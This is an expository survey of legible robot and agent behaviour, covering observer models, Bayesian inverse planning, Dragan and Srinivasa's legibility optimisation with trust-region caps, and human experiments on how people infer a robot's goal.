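# Making Agent Behaviour Legible to People: Observer Models in Human-Robot Interaction, Explainable AI and Multi-Agent Teams

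## What it means for behaviour to be legible, and why it matters

Behaviour is legible when the people watching a robot or a software agent can work out what it is trying to do. Suppose a person and a robot arm are clearing a table with two cups close together. The person waits to see which cup the arm is heading for so that she can take the other, and this helps her only if she can tell before the arm gets there. If the arm travels in a straight line, the first part of its path suits both cups about equally well, so she keeps waiting. If it swings wide, away from the cup it is going to leave, she can reach for that cup sooner.

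An observer is anyone, including another agent, who watches an agent's behaviour or reads its output and draws conclusions from it. An observer model is the agent's representation of what that observer knows, expects and will infer. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) lists what such a model may have to contain: the observer's beliefs about the agent's goals, abilities and knowledge of the situation, how much of the behaviour the observer can see, and how much reasoning the observer can do. Because an observer model is always an estimate, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes the task model the robot plans with, the person's mental model of the robot, and the robot's approximation of that mental model. The robot needs its task model as well as the approximation, because it may be unable to carry out the plan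 the person expects.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses a scene much like the one with the cups, and its definitions are the usual starting point. Legible motion enables an observer to infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. Legibility therefore depends on inferring the goal from the action, and predictability on inferring the action from the goal. Someone who sees beans going into a grinder infers that coffee is coming, while someone who knows that a friend wants coffee expects her to reach for the beans. Handwriting shows the same difference. People make some effort to write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their ordinary scrawl, which is what anyone who knows them would expect.

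Predictable motion is often legible too. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the example of a corridor with one possible destination at each end. The efficient path to one end makes no sense as a path to the other, so the expected motion is also the most revealing. When the goals are side by side, the expected motion may no longer be the most revealing.

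Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether the conflict occurs with real observers. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a reach towards one of two nearby objects, made by a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Some participants first imagined the path they expected and then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The direct path matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points. The exaggerated path scored higher on a measure that rewards early correct guesses (6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would give 2.5), but both effects were small.

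HERB was the exception, because people found its exaggerated path at least as expected as the direct one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was too big to pass the other object safely, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. Dragan and Srinivasa had assumed that everyone expects the path with the lowest cost, where a cost function assigns each path a number for how inefficient it is, but the people watching HERB had other costs in mind.

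### Task plans and the gridworld example

Motion planning finds a continuous path, while task planning finds a sequence of separate actions, such as fetching a key, opening a door and carrying a box through it. Task planning researchers adopted the terms "legible" and "predictable" from work on motion and added others, and by 2018 they were using several of these terms in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a taxonomy with three main properties, and Sreedharan and colleagues later defined a score for each.

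| Property of a plan | What the observer is unsure of | When the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Why the agent acts as it does, given a known goal | The distance between the plan and the nearest plan the observer expects gets smaller |
| Legibility | Which goal the agent has (more generally, which model it is using) | Fewer candidates remain consistent with the behaviour |
| Plan predictability | How the agent will finish, given a known goal and its first steps | Fewer completions remain; the score is proportional to 1 divided by their number |

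Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small gridworld, where an agent moves between cells and cannot go backwards. In the first version, the observer sees three possible goal cells. One plan is legible from the first step because its opening move reveals the goal. Another starts with moves consistent with all three goals, so the observer learns nothing about which is the real goal until later.

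In the second version the observer knows the goal and expects the agent to go straight to it. The agent takes a detour, because it has an arm sticking out that might hit the wall. The detour is sensible in the agent's own model. In the observer's model it is a waste of steps, and therefore inexplicable. Yet once the agent has set off on it, the observer can tell exactly how the rest will go, so the same plan has plan predictability without explicability. (Before the first step, only the straight route has both.)

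The third version reverses this. Every plan in it is as short as possible, and the observer would accept any of them as reasonable, so all are explicable. But the first action of one plan leaves only one way to finish, while the first action of each of the others leaves two. By the formula in the table, that plan scores twice as high as the others on plan predictability.

Motion planners call a path "predictable" when it matches what the observer expected, whereas task planners use the word when few ways of finishing the task remain. The motion planners' sense is closer to what task planners call explicability, even though Chakraborti and colleagues classify the early motion work as predictability. The confusion does little harm in open space, where there is one shortest line to the goal and an observer who expects efficient motion can foresee it. On a grid, several routes tie for shortest,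 so the observer cannot tell which one the agent will take, even though each matches expectation. From here on, "predictability" alone has the motion planners' sense, "plan predictability" has the task planners', and "explicability" applies to whole task plans. "Legibility" means much the same in both fields, though some planners call it transparency. For text, such as an explanation or the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, legibility means how easily a reader can follow and check it.

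The table leaves out two difficulties. The first is that the observer's verdict depends on when she gives it, since a plan that looks absurd after three steps may make sense after six, and the reverse also happens. Legibility matters most while the agent is still acting, because the end state usually shows what the goal was. The second difficulty is that the properties are hard to separate. The first gridworld example works because the observer is unsure only of the goal, and the second because she knows the goal but is mistaken about the agent. Real observers can be unsure of the goal and mistaken about the agent at the same time. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) puts the three measures into one framework and concludes that, outside limited cases, legibility and explicability cannot be fully isolated. For instance, an observer who knows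 that the agent is trying to communicate may forgive a detour that would otherwise look like a fault.

Chakraborti and colleagues think a motion planner can reasonably assume that people expect short paths. They add a caveat for complicated arms, which the case of HERB suggests is justified. They see no such default for tasks, because people differ widely in how they think a job should be done, and a model learned from a crowd may fit a particular person badly. An agent can also use an observer model to obscure its goal, by choosing the plan that is consistent with as many goals as possible.

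### Three reasons for wanting legible behaviour

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, asked for something like legible behaviour before roboticists had formulas for it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build observability and directability into an automated agent from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the agent is doing and what it will do next, and directability means that they can redirect it when they think it necessary. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, added mutual predictability, in the everyday sense that teammates can foresee one another's actions. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, built a design method for human-robot teams around all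 three requirements. Legible behaviour contributes to observability and to this everyday predictability. Its only contribution to directability is that people who understand what a machine is about to do know sooner that they need to redirect it.

First, people need to coordinate with the agent in time. This applies both to the person at the table and to a pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway, but they need to learn different things. Goyal and colleagues point out that a pedestrian needs to know on which side the robot will pass, not where it is ultimately going. In the first of their two hallway studies, each with 45 participants, people walked more smoothly when the robot's motion signalled the passing side than when it signalled the destination. So the useful thing to infer is not always the goal, as it was in the cups example. Legibility also seems to matter more for a partner than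 for a bystander. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, in which people filled tea orders alongside a robot, as evidence that legible motion suits collaboration better than merely predictable motion.

In a team, every member has this need, because each plans around the others. Klein and colleagues observe that skilled human teams become mutually predictable through long practice together, and that organisations with high staff turnover make up for the missing practice with fixed procedures. They doubt that software agents can fully join in building predictability through practice. When a system explains its decisions, the person has more time but still has to choose what to do next. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a bank's system that refuses a loan because the applicant has no collateral. If the explanation is sound, an applicant who comes back with collateral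 should get the loan.

A second reason is that people need to catch machines' mistakes. Klein and colleagues describe an aircraft whose wings are icing up unevenly. The automation compensates for the lopsided lift without alerting the crew, who may notice nothing until the system nears the limit of what it can correct. They then take over too late, or unprepared. A warning at a fixed threshold is of limited help, because in practice it tends to come too early or too late. Klein and colleagues base their argument on cases like this one and on aviation research, not on an experiment of their own. Writing about systems that explain themselves, Sreedharan and colleagues recall a Facebook prompt that asked people who had watched a video of a Black man whether they wanted to see more videos of primates. The prompt exposed an error that could have gone unseen if the system had added such videos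 to people's feeds without asking.

There is little evidence that legible motion helps people catch a robot's errors, though in principle it should, since someone who knows early where an arm is heading can stop it early. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into holes, and told them to push it onto the right course whenever they saw fit. The arm moved efficiently, legibly or in a way that obscured its target, depending on the group. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of when the arm was about to fail, but the arm's track record did make a difference. People let about 11 percent of failures pass when the arm was set to fail in three trials out of four, and about 3 percent when it was set to succeed in three out of four. With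 only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of legibility, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The last reason is that a person has to decide how far to trust the agent. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the trials that would have succeeded, people interfered needlessly with the competent arm about 10 percent of the time, against 2 percent for the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to interfere less with the competent arm because they trusted it. The researchers suggest that people held the good arm to a high standard and gave the bad one the benefit of the doubt.

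In shared control, a person steers and the robot assists, with no goal of its own. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the user needs to see the robot's current guess about the user's goal and how confident the robot is in that guess. The user can then judge when to let the robot take over more of the movement.

Klein and colleagues expected software agents working in teams to become harder to predict as they improve. People readily hand work to a simple mechanism that does the same thing every time, but they hesitate to rely on a complex one. An agent that adapts to its operator's habits may be more useful but harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt in return.

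Written explanations carry a different risk. Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training a system to produce whatever explanations make users happy, because people can be satisfied with a misleading explanation that fits what they wanted to hear. An explanation can be legible, in the sense of easy to read, without being faithful to what actually produced the decision, and the reader usually cannot tell from the text alone whether it is faithful.

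## How an observer's inferences are modelled

To choose legible behaviour, an agent must predict what a person will infer from each possible action. The usual method is based on a finding from developmental psychology that people, from infancy, interpret actions as efficient ways of reaching goals.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. After the rectangle was removed, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it moved in a straight line, even though they had not seen the straight movement before. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. With the rectangle gone, nothing justified the jump. Csibra and Gergely attribute the result to a "principle of rational action", which holds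 that an observer explains an action by a goal only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances.

*Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) proposed that one-year-olds relate the action, the end state and the physical constraints to one another without attributing any mental states. Liu (2021) lists evidence that infants in their first year represent other people's goals, what they can see and what their actions cost, but considers it an open question whether infants combine these into one theory of other people. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children assume by the age of five that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least cost. Dragan and Srinivasa cite an experiment in which infants of six and a half months attributed goals to the motion of a humanoid robot.

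An observer cannot identify an action's goal from its efficiency alone. A hand moving towards a cup is also moving towards the plate behind it. Csibra and Gergely point out in *‘Obsessed with goals’* that inferring a goal from an action is an inverse problem, which an observer can solve only by making further assumptions. Those assumptions have to be explicit in a computational model.

### Inverse planning

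Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goal would have produced them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote it as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how likely the observer thought each goal was before the agent moved. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the agent's actions would be if it had that goal. To calculate the likelihood, Baker and colleagues assumed that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually picks the best action. They also assumed that the probability of an action falls exponentially as its expected cost rises, at a rate set by a parameter β. The agent almost always takes the best action when β is high and chooses more randomly when β is low.

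Dragan and Srinivasa apply the same idea to a robot's path. An observer who has seen only part of the path can ask, for each goal, how much the agent would have wasted if that were where it was going. The waste is the cost so far, plus the cheapest way of finishing from here, minus the cheapest route from the start. The formula then becomes:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × waste)

(Strictly, the calculation should add up every way the path might continue. Dragan and Srinivasa use an approximation that needs only the cheapest one, and they leave out β, which amounts to setting it to 1.)

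Suppose two cups each stand 10 units from a robot's hand, and cost is distance. The hand moves 4 units straight towards the right-hand cup, and is then 6 units from that cup and 7 from the other. This movement adds nothing to the shortest route to the right-hand cup but adds 1 unit to the shortest route to the left-hand cup. With equal priors and β at 1, the odds in favour of the right-hand cup are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73 percent. With β at 2, the same movement gives a probability of 88 percent.

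Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Their participants watched a dot move through a simple maze, seen from above, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway, and at each stop they rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle and others had a wall with a gap. When the wall was solid, an alien that went around it could have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about equally. When there was a gap, people who saw the same movement thought B less likely, because an alien going to B would have taken the short cut through it.

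In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer stretches of the paths and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw some of an alien's past routes and judged which of two new routes it would take from a different starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of three inverse-planning models and of a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the alien last moved towards. The table gives the correlations.

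| Assumption about the agent | Goal judged during the movement | Earlier goal judged afterwards | New route predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule: look only at the latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best-fitting model differs between columns but fits very well in each, and the simple rule fits nearly as well in the first two. The models made similar predictions for most of the animations. The difference in the first experiment came mainly from a few cases in which the alien had gone around a wall with a gap and its latest steps were equally consistent with A and B. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the detour, while the simple rule predicted about equal ratings. For an arm reaching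 across an open table, "it's going where it's pointing" may therefore be nearly as good an observer model as full inverse planning. Full inverse planning matters more when there are obstacles, detours and errands.

Another reason for caution in using these results to build robots is that Baker and colleagues averaged the ratings across participants before comparing them with the models. The correlations therefore measure how well inverse planning predicts the group's average ratings, whereas a robot usually interacts with one particular person.

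### What the model has to specify

The formula is short, but a designer has to fill in every term, and a mistake in each has its own consequences.

The set of candidate goals comes first, because the formula's probabilities always add up to 1 across that set, however strange the motion. Real observers, however, can doubt every goal in the set. When Dragan and Srinivasa showed people a very exaggerated path, many began to suspect that the robot was going for neither object. The set can also contain the wrong kind of goal, such as destinations instead of passing sides in a hallway. A set of final destinations omits stops along the way. The fixed-goal model therefore failed completely in the third maze experiment, where people had worked out that some aliens always stopped at a particular place before their destination.

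If the model allows more complicated goals, it can explain any path by adding enough stops along the way. The prior limits this by making a goal with a stop less probable at the outset than a simple one, so inferring a stop takes stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues found that people reasoned similarly. They inferred a stop more readily when the detour was long, and when the alien passed through the same spot from several starting points.

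Designers often give every goal the same prior because they have no better estimate. This is harmless if the observer has no expectations, but she may well have some. In the two-cup example, suppose she thinks the left-hand cup is four times as likely because the robot has picked it up all morning. After the same 4 units of movement to the right, she gives the right-hand cup only a 40 percent chance. A robot that assumed equal priors would calculate 73 percent and conclude that she had already understood. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the prior can also include her beliefs about what the robot can do, since she is unlikely to expect it to reach for something she thinks it cannot grip.

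The cost function must match the one the observer has in mind, which may differ from the one the robot uses. Dragan and Srinivasa used the sum of squared velocities along the path, which favours smooth, direct movement. This worked for the dot on a screen but not for HERB. If a person expects the arm to keep well clear of a glass vase but the cost function leaves the vase out, the robot will wrongly predict that a detour around it will puzzle her. Baker and colleagues had an easier task, because distance is an obvious cost in a maze. But they never told participants what the aliens' costs were, and they said future research should test their assumption directly.

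The degree of rationality, β, is hard to choose. If it is too high, the robot will expect observers to infer its goal from a slight lean to one side, and will stop signalling too soon. If it is too low, the robot will exaggerate more than it needs to. The maze experiments suggest that people have no typical value that designers could measure once and reuse. The best-fitting β for the most successful model was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues attribute the low value partly to the harder task and partly to their instructions, which told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. In the third experiment, where β was highest, the paths were less erratic. The right β therefore seems to depend on the task, on what people have heard about the agent and on how the agent has been behaving.

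### What the observer sees and how closely she watches

All of this assumes that the observer sees the whole movement as the robot's own sensors record it. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) drops that assumption. Someone sitting beside a robot may barely notice its arm swing to the right, because from her seat the swing is mostly a change in depth. The method projects the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees, and calculates the cost there. In one example, the farther bottle appears higher in the side view, so the robot exaggerates upwards instead of sideways, although both paths have exactly the same cost for the robot.

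Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm with 278 online participants, who saw it from the side or at an angle. Participants guessed the goal correctly 20 percent of the time when the motion was planned for an observer who sees everything, and 44 percent of the time when it was planned for their actual viewpoint. Even then, most guesses were wrong, and the researchers concluded that arm motion may not be enough from some viewpoints. An earlier test with a moving point had shown one way the projection can mislead. The point moved upwards to signal the farther goal and then came down to reach it, and several people thought it had changed its mind.

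Part of the robot's path may also be hidden from view. Nikolaidis and colleagues assume the observer knows where the robot disappeared and how long ago, and keeps estimating where it is now. Exaggeration has no effect while the robot is hidden, so the planner sends it more or less straight through the hidden stretch and exaggerates only the visible parts of the path. Under this model, once the robot reappears, the route it took while hidden makes no difference to what the observer believes. In a study with 94 usable responses, people who had seen two different paths were about equally confident and accurate after the robot came back into view, as predicted. The model still simplifies what people do, since in a real room they have other cues to depth and may guess where a hidden hand is from the angle of the robot's base or the noise of its motors.

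Seeing the robot is not the same as paying attention to it. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a parameter λ, which divides the cost:

P(goal | motion) = exp(−cost of that goal / λ) ÷ the sum of the same term over all candidate goals

Here the cost of a goal is the cost of reaching it given the motion so far, and the priors are equal. As λ grows without limit, the probability of every goal approaches 1 divided by the number of candidates, so the observer learns nothing from the motion. As λ approaches zero, the probability of the lowest-cost goal approaches 1. At this limit the observer is certain of the lowest-cost goal, even when it is not the real one. With two goals whose costs differ by 1, the lower-cost goal has a probability of 52 percent when λ is 10, 73 percent when λ is 1, and more than 99.9 percent when λ is 0.1.

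λ is the reciprocal of β, so doubling λ has the same effect on the predicted belief as halving β or halving every cost. If people are less certain than the model predicts, a designer therefore cannot tell from their guesses alone whether they were distracted, thought the robot was erratic or cared less about the extra distance. The cause matters because a distracted person might need a beep, whereas a person who thinks the robot is erratic might need to see it behave consistently for a while.

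λ may also not describe distraction well. A large λ models a person who watches the whole movement but draws only weak conclusions from it. Someone who is texting is more likely to look up once, see half a second of motion and draw a firm conclusion. The model of hidden stretches may fit that person better. Goyal and colleagues found that distracted pedestrians still walked more smoothly beside one of the legible robots, but left the effect of different λ values to future work.

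### When the observer knows that the agent is communicating

So far, the observer has assumed that the robot is only pursuing its task. But a robot that takes a wide path to reveal its goal is moving for her benefit, and she may realise this. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) distinguishes two ways of reading intentions from actions. An observer can interpret an action as a means to a goal or as referring to something, as pointing does.

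A second level of inference captures this. The agent chooses its action partly for how little effort it takes and partly for what a simple observer would conclude from it. A more sophisticated observer knows this and uses it to infer the agent's goal. Suppose the robot can begin by moving straight ahead, which takes no extra effort, or by swinging towards one of the two cups, which takes 1 extra unit of effort for its target cup and 3 for the other. If it swings to the right, an observer who thinks it is only doing its task puts the odds at about 7 to 1 in favour of the right-hand cup (88 percent). Now suppose the robot also weights each opening move by the probability that this observer would give to the true goal. An observer who knows this puts the odds at about 55 to 1 (98 percent), because swinging towards the wrong cup would both take more effort and mislead the simple observer.

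People change their behaviour when they have an audience to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who carried out a task in a gridworld with people who carried it out to show someone else how it worked. The two groups behaved differently in the ways a two-level model predicted, and the second group gave up some efficiency to be more informative. Even a standard learning algorithm that did not account for teaching learned more from the demonstrations meant to teach.

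The study of language already had a model with the same structure, called the rational speech act model. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) considered a listener who has to pick out an object from a one-word description. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The word's literal meaning fits both blue objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, whereas a speaker who meant the blue square had no better word than "blue". If speakers choose each word in proportion to how likely a literal listener is to pick the right object from it, the probability of the blue square rises from 50 to 60 percent. A robot's swing towards a cup is like the speaker's chosen word, and the more efficient straight path is like the word the speaker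 could have used instead.

The extra level helps only if both the robot and the observer use it. If the arm swings right just to avoid a cable, an observer who takes every swing for a signal will be 98 percent sure of a wrong conclusion. An observer who doesn't know that the robot might signal may mistake a swing that is meant as a signal for a fault.

### Learned and simulated observers

The models described so far are written by hand and need very little data. Baker and colleagues contrast them with earlier plan-recognition systems, some of which needed a large set of recorded behaviour to estimate how likely each action was for each goal. A model based on efficiency can make predictions about a maze that nobody has walked through, but it is only as good as its designer's guess about what people find efficient.

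One compromise is to keep the formula and learn the cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest having the observer demonstrate the motion she would expect, then finding a cost function that gives her demonstrations low values. In 2014, doing this for an arm with many joints was still an open problem. The alternative is to keep the model and let the observer watch the robot until she knows how it moves. In their early tests, this helped when the robot's motion was already fairly natural, but it had severe limits when the cost function was unusual. They concluded that the robot and the person would probably both have to learn.

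A language model can also stand in for the observer. A designer can describe a scene and a robot's behaviour in words and ask the model how a person watching would interpret it, without listing goals or costs. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this for four kinds of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and deliberately obscure. They first checked that human participants could answer the questions, then put the same questions to language models. The models did very well on the original questions but much worse when the researchers made changes that should not have mattered, such as adding irrelevant context. Verma and colleagues concluded that the good scores had been misleading.

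Those models are now old, and newer ones may well be steadier. But the test is still worth running before using any language model in place of a person, because a planner that searches thousands of possible behaviours will tend to find the ones its simulated observer misjudges.

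## Robot motion that reveals its goal early

An observer model lets a robot predict what a person will conclude from a movement. To move legibly, the robot must start with the intended conclusion and find a path that leads the person to it. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) introduced a method for this that later work still builds on. The method scores each path by how early it reveals the goal, then changes the path little by little to raise the score, within a limit on how strange the path may become.

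### The legibility score

The calculation starts from the inverse-planning formula, in which a goal becomes less likely the more the robot would have wasted by heading for it. The cost so far counts towards the waste for every goal alike, so it cancels when the observer compares them. This leaves:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × (V(start) − V(now)))

Here V is the lowest cost of reaching that goal from a given point, and β is the observer's estimate of how rational the robot is. The term in the inner brackets is the progress the hand has made towards the goal. Under this model, the observer's belief depends on where the hand started and where it is now, but not on the route between them. If the hand makes a loop and returns to the same spot, the calculated belief doesn't change.

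The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t as the weight, where T is the movement's duration. This weight falls steadily to zero, so a path gains almost nothing by revealing its goal only at the end.

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for a cup at (1, 3), with another cup at (−1, 3). Cost is path length, β is 3, and the observer at first thinks each cup is equally likely to be the goal. Each cup is 3.16 units from the start.

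If the hand goes straight to its cup, it passes through (1/3, 1), which is 2.11 units from the right-hand cup and 2.40 from the left-hand one. It has made about 0.30 units more progress towards the right-hand cup, so the odds are e to the power of 3 × 0.30, or about 2.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.71. If the hand instead goes to (1, 1) and then straight up, it is 2.00 units from the right-hand cup and 2.83 from the left-hand one when it reaches (1, 1). The odds there are 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. The table also includes a much wider detour, through (3, 1). The last column assumes that the hand moves at a constant speed along each path and takes the same time over all of them.

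| Path | Extra length | Probability of the right-hand cup when the hand reaches height 1 | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | none | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Through (1, 1) | 8% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Through (3, 1) | 89% | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The small detour adds 0.09 to the score and makes the path 8 percent longer. The wide detour adds another 0.09 but makes the path nearly twice as long as the straight one.

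### Finding a better path

Dragan and Srinivasa find a legible path using gradient ascent, which improves a solution through many small changes. The method starts with the path the observer would expect, represented as a chain of points. For each point, it calculates the direction that would raise the legibility score fastest. It then moves the points slightly in those directions, spreading each change along the chain to keep the path smooth, and repeats the process.

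Dragan and Srinivasa measured cost by summed squared velocity, not path length. With that cost and two goals, the best shift is always in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one, so the path bulges away from the wrong goal. Animators have long used such exaggeration to make a character's intentions clear. Dragan stresses in her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, that the robot's exaggeration came out of the mathematics and that nobody programmed it in.

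How far the path bulges depends on the scene. It needs more exaggeration when the objects are close together or close to the hand. If the robot is reaching for the middle object in a row of three, the most legible path is straight, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the others. More worryingly, in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the method moved the path much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because this helped distinguish the goals.

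The method has two practical weaknesses. Gradient ascent can stop at a path that no small change would improve, even though a very different path would score higher. The method also requires the lowest cost of reaching every goal from every point along the path. If the cost is squared velocity and the arm moves in open space, a formula gives this value, and the calculation runs in real time even for an arm with many joints. If the arm must also avoid obstacles, there is no such formula and the robot needs an approximation.

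### Why the optimisation needs a limit

The score doesn't limit how large the bulge can grow. In the example with the cups, moving the hand further right at height 1 always raises the probability of the right-hand cup, though never above 0.998. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with their own cost function and two goals, the optimisation can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable.

This happens because the formula only compares the goals with each other. By the time the hand reaches (3, 1), it has wasted 2.8 units if it is going to the right-hand cup and 4.5 if it is going to the left-hand one. Neither goal explains the movement well, but the right-hand cup explains it better, so the formula gives that cup a probability close to 1.

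A real observer can also conclude that the robot is doing something other than going to a cup. Suppose she gives this possibility a fixed weight of 0.01, where a perfectly efficient movement to a cup would have a weight of 1. Allowing for it lowers her belief that the robot is going to the right-hand cup from 92 to 91 percent on the path through (1, 1), and from 99 to 2 percent on the path through (3, 1). The 0.01 is invented, but with any fixed weight, a wide enough detour would bring her belief close to zero.

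Dragan and Srinivasa did not add this possibility to their observer model. Instead, they capped the cost of the path:

C(path) ≤ β

They call the cap β, which is unrelated to the rationality parameter. Paths within the cap form what they call a trust region, where the observer model is reliable enough to use. Below the cap, the optimisation runs as before. Once the path reaches it, the method allows only changes that raise the legibility score without raising the cost. In the example, a cap of 3.5 would allow the path through (1, 1), which is 3.41 units long, and rule out the one through (3, 1), which is 5.99. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the cap keeps the robot away from paths where the model fails but does not correct the model.

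### What people concluded from the paths

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) first reported the experiment with 432 recruits. The experiment tested whether a path with a higher calculated legibility score was also more legible to people; it did not test the optimisation. Higher-scoring paths were more legible, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in people's results (effect size .02).

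The improvement was clear for the dot and the robot HERB, and weaker for the human arm. People watching the human usually guessed correctly but took longer to decide. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slight oddity makes them less confident. If so, a humanlike robot should exaggerate less than a plainly mechanical one.

Before watching, participants in the same experiment also drew the path they expected. For the dot and the human they drew roughly straight lines, but for HERB the drawings were split between straight lines and curves like the exaggerated path. Among the five people questioned about HERB afterwards, one thought it would be more careful than a person, another expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. (Even for the human arm, the evidence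 that people expected the direct path is uncertain. The paper counts the result as support but prints a p value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028.)

In the trust-region study, Dragan and Srinivasa tested the optimisation itself with seven slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. One video showed the straight path, and the other six showed the most legible path under caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one video and stopped it on recognising the goal. They had 297 usable responses. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and average legibility was highest at 40. The effect size was .2, ten times as large as in the earlier experiment.

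They had expected legibility to fall again at the highest caps, but it did not fall significantly. Individual responses to the extreme paths showed that most people had stopped the video near the beginning, while others had waited until the dot arrived. Hardly anyone had answered in the middle, so the measure could not show whether that part of the movement was confusing.

In a follow-up study, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then guessed the goal. Those who saw the path capped at 40 guessed correctly more often, and were more confident, than those who saw the straight path or the path capped at 320. People who saw the path capped at 320 were also much more likely to believe that the dot was going to neither goal. The evidence for this last result is stronger than the evidence on confidence. For the difference in confidence between caps of 40 and 320, the paper reports a p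 value of 0.45, which would mean no reliable difference, but the test statistic beside it implies a value of about 0.02.

The best cap, 40, applies only to that scene and cost function, so a designer cannot simply copy it to another robot. Dragan and Srinivasa propose learning the cap from the user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is.

### The dispute over exaggeration

Other researchers have questioned whether a robot needs to exaggerate. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people in front of Baxter, a real two-armed robot, with a row of cups on the table, ten of which were possible targets. While the arm moved, participants turned a physical pointer towards the cup they thought it was going for. Each participant watched 150 movements of five kinds.

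People generally settled on the correct cup soonest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup all the way. An exaggerated curve, also with the hand pointing at the cup, came second. The same straight line was less legible when the hand pointed down at the table. The least legible path was usually the one that changed the arm's joint angles least, which is what many motion planners produce. It often carried the hand past the cup and back again. People got better at reading this path with practice, but it remained less legible than the straight, pointing movement.

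This is weaker evidence against exaggeration than it first appears. The straight path did better than the curved one on average, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in any pairwise test. They also think their result differs from the earlier work because of the number of targets. With only two objects, swinging away from one can only suggest the other, but in a crowded row the swing may suggest a neighbour of the target.

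Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gives the same answer. Suppose the worked example has a third cup at (3, 3), and the observer initially thinks all three cups are equally likely. The point (1, 1) lies exactly on the straight line from the start to the new cup. If the hand passes through that point, the observer now assigns the true goal a probability of only 31 percent, down from 92. On the direct path, the probability at the same height is 49 percent. An optimiser that took all three cups into account would not choose the swing. Zhao and colleagues took the idea of exaggeration from the earlier work but did not use its optimiser to fit each curve to the other cups, so their experiment is evidence against exaggerating without regard to those cups more than against the method.

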